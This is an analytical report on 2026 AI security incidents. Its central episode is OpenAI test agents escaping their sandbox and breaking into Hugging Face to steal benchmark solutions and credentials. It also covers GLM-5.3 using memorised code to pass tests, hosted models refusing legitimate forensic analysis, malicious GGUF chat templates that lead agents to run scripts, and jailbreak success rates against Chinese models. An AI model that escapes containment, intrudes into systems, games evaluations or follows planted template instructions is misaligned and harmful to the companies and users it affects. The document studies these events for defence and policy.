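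The evidence of real victims is stronger here than in the Privacy Filter case. Pluto Security saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later, perhaps because an administrator had noticed. The attacker's main wallet received about $5,000. The evidence about the attacker's background is also more direct, and includes comments in simplified Chinese, control servers on Alibaba's cloud and matching hours of activity. Pluto Security thinks the attacker speaks Chinese and wanted money, but has not identified anyone. Although these files did not come from Alibaba, a ban on Chinese models might have kept a company away from them, as it might have with the four borrowed names in April.

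### What Hugging Face checks and what still gets through

Hugging Face scans every file for malware whenever someone changes a repository, and warns users if it finds a problem, according to its *Malware Scanning* page. It also uses scanners from Protect AI and JFrog. Carreira and Quintero's *Hugging Face and VirusTotal collaborate to strengthen AI security* describes how more than 2.2 million public repositories are also checked against VirusTotal's database of known malware. Publishers can protect their accounts with two-factor login and sign their changes, but these measures do not stop a stranger from opening an account called Open-OSS. Hugging Face does not appear to have announced any change to its trending list or account names in response to the May attack.

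Scanning the repository's files could not have found the password stealer in the Privacy Filter attack, because the script downloaded it from elsewhere. The attacker could also replace it without changing anything on Hugging Face. A scanner would have had to flag the script's behaviour as suspicious. The Protect AI and JFrog scanners failed to flag the harmful code in the most popular fake Qwen2 model, which was ordinary Python. Hugging Face and ModelScope removed the accounts from the first wave of the Qwen2 campaign, but 19 more repositories appeared within days.

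On November 24 an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 published a fake Llama model that stole login details. *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (ThreatRoundup, 2026) reports JFrog's finding that the code ran on the agent's own machine 14 seconds after the upload and exposed the agent's keys. Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published another malicious model, and Hugging Face gave no warning about it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

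Two days later Düzgün, of the security project Malspark, scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, reports five malicious models with 2,428 downloads. The title counts these downloads as victims, though Düzgün acknowledges in the text that the number of people may be lower. In two of the models, the attacker had attached a remote-control program to the end of the GGUF file, which the software that runs the model does not read. The attacker later changed the chat template so that the model's replies would prompt users to run a command that unpacked the program. The other three used altered templates to make AI agents download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had shown earlier in the year that such templates could pass Hugging Face's scans.

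Five in 3.27 million is a very low rate, but Düzgün counted only malicious GGUF files, and attackers also use other parts of the site. In December, The Hacker News' *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (2026) reported 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces (pages for running applications) that advertised fake computer game cheats. One of the installers contained a password stealer.

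Removing a file from Hugging Face does not remove copies on other sites. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five of Düzgün's repositories by November 29, but that one of the files was still on Ollama, another site for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Cornelißen identified the file without downloading it by matching its SHA-256 hash to the one Düzgün had published.

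## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and the Chinese model used to investigate it

The fake Privacy Filter harmed people who ran a stranger's script. Two months later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's own systems and came much closer to the files that developers already trust. Hugging Face tried to study the attack with American models, but they refused to process the evidence, so it used a Chinese model instead.

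### From the break-in to OpenAI's admission

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can find and exploit software flaws. It tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and a more capable research prototype that it did not plan to release. OpenAI had made both models less likely to refuse hacking tasks and had left out the filters that normally block such work, to measure the most they could do (OpenAI, 2026). The models had no direct internet access, but they got out through a previously unknown flaw in the test environment's software. They inferred that Hugging Face might store the test's solutions and broke in to get them.

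OpenAI's August technical report dates the compromise of Hugging Face to July 11–13. Hugging Face's own reconstruction starts on July 9 because it includes the agents' earlier activity on other companies' servers. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), counts about 17,600 actions up to the afternoon of July 13. About 44% of them took place on Saturday, July 11, according to the daily figures in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) by the Italian IT company noze.

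Hugging Face made the attack public on July 16. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) said that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but that the company did not know which model the system used. OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible. On July 27, Hugging Face published *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), the technical timeline that noze and Schneier on Security discuss.

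### What the agents reached

The agents got in by uploading datasets, which anyone with an account can do. Hugging Face's servers open uploaded datasets, for example to show their first few rows. The agents' datasets exploited two flaws in this process, so they endangered Hugging Face before anyone downloaded them. One flaw exposed a server's own files, including credentials for other internal systems, and the other let the agents run commands on the server.

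According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of the servers that process datasets and gained full control of at least one production machine. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, code repositories and internal messaging, and downloaded four private code repositories. Ordinary mistakes made this easier. For example, noze describes a shared account wrongly configured with administrator rights over several groups of servers.

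The agents also used a stolen key to draft a change to Hugging Face's source code, but the draft never went into the code the company runs. Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes or branches, according to noze. OpenAI's report describes a branch that had since disappeared, so the review presumably covered only what remained.

Customers lost little. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets, which appear to hold material from ExploitGym and a similar test called CyberGym. They also read some records of users' searches. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, the agents passed files to one another through public datasets on Hugging Face, which left stolen material in public view, though encrypted.

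Hugging Face's first disclosure called its software "verified clean", and noze reports that the published packages matched their expected hashes. For public models, datasets and applications, the disclosure said only that the company had found no evidence of tampering. By July 27, Hugging Face stated that the attack had affected none of these except the five datasets. OpenAI's report describes no altered public models either, and OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the agents had done in both companies' networks. Neither company is a neutral party, however, and noze noted in July that no independent investigator had yet confirmed Hugging Face's account.

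### How altered weights would have spread

The agents could have altered at least some models. On July 10 one of them found credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and confirmed that the credentials allowed uploads. Anyone with upload credentials for an account can replace the model weights in it, and the change looks like an ordinary update by the owner. It is less clear whether the agents' access to internal servers would have let them overwrite models in other accounts.

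According to OpenAI, the agents did make a substitution of this kind inside the company. They replaced a stored copy of trusted CyberGym software with their own version under the same name, to try to get the test system to run it. OpenAI found no sign that any system ran it.

Suppose an intruder had taken over the account of Heron, the imaginary lab, that Saturday and uploaded a version of Heron-8B with a backdoor. Until Heron noticed on Monday and restored the original, every program that downloaded the latest version would have received the altered file. Developers in China would have received it through mirrors such as hf-mirror.com. A volunteer like quickpack might have compressed it and published the result under another name, and companies might have copied it to their own servers. Restoring the original on Hugging Face would not have corrected any of these copies.

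A replacement left up for even one weekend could reach a lot of computers. Lambert and Brand counted 152.4 million downloads of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in the 22 months after its release, or about 230,000 a day. At that rate, a replacement would have more than 450,000 recorded downloads in two days. Recorded downloads overstate real use, but some would end up in real products.

An American company that used only Llama would have been as exposed as one that used Qwen. Chinese developers could have stayed safe by downloading from ModelScope, as long as nobody had copied the altered file there.

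ModelScope would also have made the change easier to detect. Where a lab publishes the same file on both sites, anyone can compare the two hashes, and an intruder at Hugging Face cannot change the copy on ModelScope. Users could also compare the new file with a copy they had saved before the attack. A signature made with a key kept off the platform would have exposed the change without a second copy. Users would probably not have noticed the change by trying out the model.

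Checking the whole site is harder because Hugging Face would need hashes of about three million models, recorded before the attack and stored where the intruder could not reach them. It would then have to separate malicious changes from owners' many legitimate updates. Owners are best placed to spot uploads they did not make, and Hugging Face advised users to replace their access credentials and review recent account activity.

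### Five days without a culprit

Between July 16 and July 21, the public knew that an AI agent had broken into Hugging Face, the largest model repository, but nobody had said whose agent it was. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that the agent had stolen cloud credentials. Hugging Face thought the agent might have run on a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed, or on an open-weight model without restrictions. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, assumed that people had started the attack. He believed the company had caught it before "the initiating humans were put in the loop" (Forlini, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, 2026).

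Forlini's article names no suspect, and the danger of falsely accusing China remained hypothetical. Suspecting China would have been easy, because Moonshot had released Kimi K3 that same week and Forlini describes deep worry in Washington about the speed of Chinese progress. The security expert Bruce Schneier later asked readers of Schneier on Security to imagine that the model had come from a Chinese company, and concluded that this "would be an international crisis".

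That seems plausible. An intruder had stolen credentials and private source code from a company whose files run inside products worldwide. If American officials had believed China was responsible, they could have treated the theft as preparation for a larger attack, and supporters of a ban on Chinese models would have had a powerful argument. OpenAI's admission might have come too late to undo any measures the two governments had already taken.

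The technical evidence would not have quickly shown who was behind the break-in. noze reports that the agents set up no servers of their own and worked entirely through public services, so their traffic led back to websites that anyone can use. Agents from a Chinese lab or an intelligence service could have left a similar trail.

OpenAI identified itself as the source of the break-in partly by luck. On July 17 it contacted Hugging Face only as a customer, asking whether its own data was safe. Two days later, a monitoring alert about agents inside OpenAI's network led its staff to an outside storage account, where they found Hugging Face credentials. At first they saw no link to the attack Hugging Face had disclosed. On July 20 Hugging Face confirmed that it had replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and that OpenAI's server name and the same storage account appeared in its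 own records.

The server name in Hugging Face's records pointed to OpenAI, but by itself it could just as easily have meant that OpenAI was another victim, so the companies had to compare their findings. They already did business together, and OpenAI was willing to share the results. A Chinese lab whose agents had escaped might have been slower to come forward, and an American victim might not have believed its explanation. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier warnings could have led it to respond sooner. After a similar attack, a government would be wise to ask AI labs at home and abroad to check their test systems before it accuses another state.

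### Why Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2

To find out what the agents had done, Hugging Face had to analyze more than 17,000 recorded events, many of which the agents had encoded. Its staff first sent the material to hosted American models. The requests contained real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safeguards, which could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, blocked them. Hugging Face did not name the models at first. Fortune later identified them as Anthropic's, and both noze and *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* name Claude Opus and Fable.

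The providers had reasons to be strict. In other recent attacks, hackers had fooled models by pretending to do defensive work, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report. The US government had also put pressure on them. Forlini writes that in June the Trump administration used export controls to block Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after hearing that someone had got around Fable's safeguards against its use for hacking.

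Hugging Face then ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The model helped staff reconstruct the order of events, decode the agents' messages and list the credentials they had touched. The decoding made a large difference because a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, according to noze. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. The attackers' data, including the credentials, also stayed on the company's systems.

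Some accounts give GLM-5.2 a larger role. The Reuters report says it helped "rein in" the rogue agent. Delangue described a Chinese open model as a core tool in stopping the attack, according to Qianlong's *抱抱脸CEO：在使用中国AI模型问题上 美国不要“自废武功* (2026), which carried a Chinese state radio report of an interview with American media. But Hugging Face's disclosure mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the log analysis. A separate AI-assisted monitoring system had detected the attack, and the disclosure does not say which model that system used. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) also places the Chinese model's work after Hugging Face's security team had contained the intrusion.

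### Nvidia's copy of the model

Delangue said in the same interview that Hugging Face had used a version redistributed by Nvidia rather than Zhipu's original files. Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face. NVIDIA (2026) describes a compressed copy of GLM-5.2, released on June 25, that stores most of the model's 753 billion weights in four bits each. Compression hardly changed its performance. On a set of graduate-level science questions, for example, it scored 89.39, compared with 89.52 for an eight-bit version.

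Delangue concluded that a model can be completely safe to use in the United States even if it comes from China. Nvidia's involvement gives only limited support for this. Nvidia did no further training, and its copy performs almost exactly like the original, so it could well have kept any hidden behaviour. Nvidia lists Zhipu's training data as undisclosed, yet on the same page it answers "Yes" to whether there is provenance for all the training data. Its example command for starting the model also lets the loading software run code from the repository, so anyone who uses the command has to trust Nvidia's files as well as Zhipu's weights.

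The way Hugging Face used the model probably protected the company more. Hugging Face controlled the servers, and its engineers could check the model's conclusions against the logs. One danger was that the attackers' text might contain instructions that hijacked the model. GLM-5.2 was a fairly good choice in that respect, given how well it had resisted hijacking in CAISI's tests.

Using a Chinese model would have been harder to justify if the suspects had been Chinese. A developer could in principle train a model to overlook evidence against certain groups, and CrowdStrike's tests of DeepSeek suggest that a politically sensitive subject can affect a model's unrelated work even if the developer did not intend it. When Hugging Face began its analysis, it could not rule out a Chinese attacker. Investigators in that position could run an American open model on the same logs and look into any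 differences between the two models' results.

American law did not prevent Hugging Face from using GLM-5.2, although *Chinese Z.ai's latest model tops AI ranking charts* (James, 2026) describes Zhipu as blacklisted. Zhipu is on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. The list restricts what Americans can send to Zhipu, but it doesn't stop them from downloading models that the company releases for free.

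### Whether Chinese origin mattered

In *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, Sherman (2026) argues that the case undermines a zero-sum view of AI security. Sherman accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors and that they undercut American competitors. But if Washington had banned them for these reasons, Sherman writes, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that refused to help, and foreign hackers would have known that American companies lacked the best tools. Sherman concludes that policymakers should test how useful and risky a model is for a particular purpose, instead of sorting models by country.

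The advice is sound, but the hypothetical leaves out American open-weight models. A ban on Chinese models would still have allowed Hugging Face to run OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b or Nvidia's Nemotron on its own servers. Its options in July differed in two ways that mattered for the investigation:

| Option | Would it analyse the attack data? | Would the data stay on Hugging Face's servers? |
|---|---|---|
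| Hosted American model, ordinary access | No, the provider's safeguards blocked it | No |
| Hosted American model, trusted access | Probably | No |
| GLM-5.2 on Zhipu's servers | Probably | No, it would go to Zhipu |
| GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's servers | Yes | Yes |
| American open model on Hugging Face's servers | Unknown | Yes |

Hugging Face's disclosure mentions no attempt to use an American open model. Such a model would probably have done a good part of the job, though more slowly. The best one trailed several Chinese models in the ranking that the House committees later cited, so it would probably have made more mistakes. GLM-5.2 can also take in up to a million tokens at once, which is useful for long logs. But reading commands and undoing a known encoding is easier than discovering new flaws, and engineers could have corrected a weaker model as it worked. An American open model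 might have refused some requests too, but users can retrain an open-weight model to refuse less.

The model's open weights therefore mattered more than its Chinese origin. With them, investigators could keep the evidence in-house, and no provider could block a request. GLM-5.2's looser safeguards saved time because nobody had to retrain it first. Its origin mattered mainly because American companies had not released an open model as good. A better American open model would remove much of the need for a Chinese one in cases like this, which is a reason for the US government to encourage such releases whether or not it restricts Chinese models.

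Delangue wrote that all defenders "need more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones". WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue* reports that Thomas Wolf, another co-founder, also sees the attack as a reason for wide access to open models. Both run a company whose business depends on open models, though that does not make them wrong. The company's disclosure is more cautious and says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

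The attack itself is a reason for caution, because OpenAI had deliberately reduced the restrictions on the American models that broke into Hugging Face's systems. Łukasz Olejnik, a researcher at King's College London, warned in the Reuters report that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage while attackers can still get capable models. That was only partly true here, because nobody outside OpenAI could have used the prototype that did most of the damage. His warning applies better to capable models that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3.

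Much of what helps an investigator understand an attack also helps someone repeat it, so a provider that simply stopped refusing requests for such help would assist attackers too. But David Sacks, the Trump administration's former adviser on AI, saw "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue", though the administration he had served had blocked Anthropic's models over weak safeguards the month before.

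Chinese state media presented the case as a victory for China's approach to AI. *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent* (Chen, Tao and Chen, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes an expert who blames "structural flaws in the US' closed approach" and recommends openness and sharing. The expert is right that open weights helped, but this supports open models from any country. China's government has itself blocked Hugging Face since at least 2023, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest flagship private in November. Hugging Face also used an American company's copy of the Chinese model, hosted on an American website.

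Other Chinese coverage focused more on the agents. EconoTimes describes an August article in Science and Technology Daily about how defenders could recognise dangerous behaviour and limit the harm when several agents work together. Those questions would have mattered just as much if Hugging Face had used an American model to investigate.

### Trusted access for defenders

OpenAI responded to complaints about the refusals that stopped Hugging Face's first attempt by adding the company to Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme that lets approved defenders use its models for security work. OpenAI checks these customers in advance, so it no longer has to guess from each request whether a defender or an attacker sent it. In comments to Reuters, Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, recommended this general approach, which he called "controlled capability allocation".

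However, a defender has to join before an attack, and Hugging Face joined only afterwards. The provider also decides who qualifies, and Delangue objects to a system that serves only "a few selected ones". Governments can interfere too, as when the June export controls forced Anthropic's models off the market at short notice. Nobody could have remotely withdrawn the copy of GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's servers.

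Victims who use trusted access also send their evidence to an outside company. If Hugging Face had used OpenAI's programme in July, it would have given its stolen credentials and attack logs to the company whose models had broken in. This might have revealed the culprit sooner, because the records contained OpenAI's server name, but a victim would not normally want a potential suspect to hold the evidence.

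Self-hosting avoids these problems but costs more to set up. Nvidia's example command for GLM-5.2 spreads the model across eight Nvidia processors, which many small organisations do not have. They could rent the hardware or use a smaller model, if they tested it beforehand. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026), published on Hugging Face on July 20, is a guide to setting up an open model for defence in advance. A company that can afford both could use trusted access for difficult technical questions and its own model for material that must not leave its servers.

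### Legal aftermath

Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement before it knew who was responsible. On his blog, Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a self-copying program that spread out of control in 1988 and whose author, Robert Morris, was convicted under that law. Intent would be harder to prove against OpenAI, because Morris released the worm on purpose, while OpenAI says it did not intend its models to leave the test environment.

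California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the Los Angeles Times, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

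## Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3: downloadable Chinese models that can find and exploit software flaws

OpenAI never released the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, but that same summer Moonshot and Zhipu published the weights of Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which have some of the same skills. Both models can find security flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in or steal data. A signature could confirm that a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 is genuine, but it would not prevent someone from using the model in an attack.

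### Kimi K3 in British and American tests

Moonshot launched K3 as a hosted model on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish its weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI released their joint results on July 23, so the public knew roughly what the model could do before anyone could download it.

One of their two tests was ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws that Google has since fixed in V8, the part of its Chrome browser that runs websites' code. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that the model receives a version of V8 with the flaw, along with the fix, and has to write an exploit. A program then checks for 16 separate achievements, from reaching the flaw to running any code the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and Zhipu's earlier GLM-5.2 scored 24%, including credit for partial progress. K3 completed a full exploit for none of the 41 flaws,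 while the best American models did so for 20 on average.

The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to measure its success rate, which could be below 1% or above 40%.

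UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it and gives it initial access. The simulated network had no defenders, and the test did not penalize K3 for actions that would normally set off alarms, so a company with a competent security team would be a harder target.

The testers switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, and K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The test therefore compares the models' skill fairly, but it overstates how much more useful the American models are to criminals. Someone who signs up for a hosted American model gets the version with safeguards, which may help them less than K3 would.

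### GLM-5.3 and the comparison with Mythos Preview

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Zhipu delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. By Zhipu's own figures, GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known flaws in real software. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that it did less well than Western models on other security tests.

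Government testers confirmed that GLM-5.3 was a large improvement. In September CAISI judged it the most capable open-weight model for cybersecurity so far. In October Japan's AI Safety Institute found that its ability to develop attack code was more than twice its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with its Claude Mythos Preview, which it had released only to selected defenders in April because of its hacking skills. GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 12% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In May, Cheng and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, had predicted that models at the level of Mythos Preview would become widely available within six to twelve months. If the comparison is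 right, such a model became widely available in a little over three months.

*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of Anthropic's simulated tests. The same techniques did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic sells closed models, so it benefits when people worry about open ones, but other testers also found little resistance. GLM-5.3 refused none of the offensive tasks that the security company Irregular gave it.

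### Irregular's 13 attack scenarios

Irregular's 13 scenarios drew on real incidents. The model had to choose a route into a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover when something failed. GLM-5.3 completed three scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. In those three, it used one compromised application to reach internal services, moved between machines and extracted the target data. In a separate assessment that included some different scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten.

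Counting whether a model succeeds "at least once" makes it look more reliable than it is. A model that succeeds in one attempt out of five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The low success rate per attempt matters less to a criminal who can keep trying against many companies than to one who has a single chance before the target notices.

Irregular also asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws deliberately added to open-source code. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used its memory of the original code. A model that remembers the original can spot the change without analysing the program. In further tests, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce memorised code, but it repeatedly did so. Irregular had seen closed models use memorised code too,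 so high scores on tests built from well-known software may overstate how well any model would do on unfamiliar code.

### Six versions of Firefox

The research group Epoch AI largely avoided the memory problem in an experiment by using security fixes newer than the model. Mozilla adds fixes to the public code of its Firefox browser before users receive them in an update. In the meantime, an attacker can study a fix to work out the flaw.

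*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes a test of GLM-5.3 on six Firefox versions released between September 17 and October 26. For each version, the researchers gave the model up to 48 hours and only the information that was public when that version came out. Every time, the model built a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Its fastest attempt took 12 hours. The attacks on the most recent versions also relied on a second, unpublished flaw. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it on October 27.

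Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, but the researchers spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline environment. They spent about as much on similar attacks against Chrome, but none succeeded. Better instructions or a stronger model might change the Chrome result. Moonshot planned to publish the weights of a stronger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November.

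Ament and colleagues described the task to the model as a security exercise, but their requests otherwise looked like a real attacker's. No provider, including Zhipu, blocked the requests. If an attacker runs the weights privately, there is no provider to block them.

### Why estimates of the gap differ

Several groups have estimated how many months open models trail closed ones in hacking:

| Tester | Open model | Basis of comparison | Estimated gap |
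|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Simulated network attacks | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Cyber assessment | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Combined cyber index | 6–7 months |

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), explains the institute's two figures. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which range from problems a data analyst could solve to ones that need over ten years' experience in security. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

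AISI treats the larger gap as weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. A model may also stall because it loses track of a long plan, even if it has the hacking skills for the next step. Irregular's results also suggest that open models are further behind on long attacks. Irregular saw closed models begin a similar progression with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, eight months before GLM-5.3 came out.

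The estimates from CAISI and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* are harder to reconcile because both concern GLM-5.3. *Open-weight models* puts it six to seven months behind the best closed models, which makes it level with those of January or February. But CAISI had already judged GLM-5.2 to be level with Opus 4.6, which dates from February. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 is four months behind, which makes it level with the best closed models of April, when Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview and OpenAI introduced GPT-5.5. AISI calls the improvement in those two models one of the largest it has seen.

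After a jump like that, a small difference in scores can produce a large difference in the estimated lag. Suppose the best closed model scores 40 in February and 70 in April, and an open model scores 60 in August. The open model is four months behind if it is matched to the closed model with the nearest score, but six months behind if it is matched to the latest one it has beaten. CAISI and Epoch AI may therefore disagree less about GLM-5.3's ability than their estimates imply. They also combine different tests, and a model that is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them will score higher on some combinations than on others.

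AISI and Epoch AI both found that open models were still behind. The gap has narrowed since AISI measured it at six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models were about four months behind in general ability, a smaller gap than it later found in hacking.

A model that is several months behind can still be useful to attackers if it is cheap. AISI estimates that, at the developers' advertised prices, a full-length attempt at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far as the other two, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

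### Why publication cannot be undone

Anthropic could withdraw the two models that the US government blocked in June, but Zhipu cannot withdraw copies of GLM-5.3 that others have downloaded. According to Baptista and Chen, Zhipu said it had trained the model to reject malicious tasks and added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work. Only the training is part of the weights, so someone who runs the model privately can leave out the screening and monitoring, and can often reverse the training too.

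Removing the original model from a repository does little once others have copied it. If the imaginary lab Heron withdrew Heron-8B, quickpack's copy and everything built from it would remain, and Hugging Face could not find those altered versions by matching hashes.

The research company 10a Labs measured this kind of copying in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*. It searched Hugging Face for models published between January 2024 and early March 2026 whose safeguards had been removed, and used a language model to sort the results. It found 3,471 such models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per model. One account had altered 192 models, and other people had made roughly 1,800 copies of these. Taking down that account's uploads would leave most of the copies in place.

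Three accounts are responsible for 52% of the compressed copies. The second largest has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data, taking 936 copies with it, or about 11% of those on the site. Removing the largest accounts would therefore remove many copies from Hugging Face, but copies also exist on other sites such as Ollama, where one of Düzgün's malicious files remained after Hugging Face disabled it.

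Of the repositories of models without safeguards that 10a Labs found, 57% were based on Western models and 38% on Chinese ones. The rest were based on models from other countries or had no identifiable origin. Meta's Llama accounted for about half of the Western share. Chinese models' share of new uploads rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025 and then stayed between 43% and 51%. A ban on new Chinese models would not affect existing copies of Llama, Gemma and Mistral.

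Removing safeguards has also become more common. The number of newly altered models rose from about 89 to 338 a month after a tool that automated the work appeared in November 2025.

We can learn little from these figures about what attackers have done with GLM-5.3 or K3, because 10a Labs finished collecting data before either was released. About 41% of the repositories it found held models with only 3 to 8 billion weights, which run on ordinary laptops. GLM-5.3 is much larger. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a base model of 700 billion weights, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* gives 320 billion. Even 320 billion weights would take up about 160 gigabytes when compressed to four bits each. Few hobbyists can run a model that size at home, but a criminal group could rent the computers to do it.

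10a Labs also found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended models without safeguards. It classed 411 (25%) as openly malicious, including tools for fraud and for writing malware. The rest could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. The count does not measure how often anyone uses these tools successfully.

### The case for giving defenders the same models

A model that can find flaws for attackers can also find them for the software's developers to fix. Zhipu says that GLM-5.3 found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, 1,097 of them of medium to high severity. Some were about 40 years old. *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) reports that Zhipu released the model along with OpenVuln, a service that scans code for such flaws.

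Zhipu argues that small security teams and volunteers who maintain free software should have these tools too, not only customers approved by a few companies. Mythos Preview has found more than 10,000 flaws through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for selected defenders. A small project outside the programme can't use Mythos Preview, but it could run GLM-5.3 on rented computers, without the refusals that Hugging Face met from hosted models in July. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders but criticise its safeguards.

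Zhipu's total counts flaws found, and developers still have to confirm each report, write a fix and get it to users. The Firefox experiment shows how an attacker can exploit the delay in that last step, since publishing a fix can reveal the flaw before the fix reaches users. Firefox and Chrome now issue updates every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to write an attack. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep security fixes private until they are ready to send them out, and shorten the time between testing and release.

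Giving defenders early access helps with this. Anthropic's selected partners had Mythos Preview for about four months before Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, which gave them time to fix flaws before most attackers had a comparable tool. Zhipu's two-week delay served the same purpose by letting vetted security partners test the model first. But two weeks is a short time to find and repair thousands of flaws, and the defenders who most need a free model are probably the slowest to install updates.

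The defenders' case is strongest for models that are no better than what attackers already have. K3 added little to the danger from skilled criminals or intelligence services, who can find flaws without it, though it may help people who lack those skills. GLM-5.3's release is harder to justify, because in Anthropic's tests it performed almost as well as a model that the public could not use. Zhipu could have given defenders a longer head start and still released the model openly.

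### What the Entity List means for Zhipu's models

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on the Entity List in January 2025, saying the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. Companies such as Nvidia now need a licence to sell Zhipu advanced chips. But Nvidia could publish its own compressed copy of GLM-5.2, because publishing a model for everyone is not the same as supplying Zhipu.

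Because the list restricts exports, not downloads, an American cloud company can generally host GLM-5.3 for its customers. Zhipu released the weights under the MIT licence, so the company does not need to pay Zhipu or sign a contract with it. Hugging Face can likewise distribute files that Zhipu uploads.

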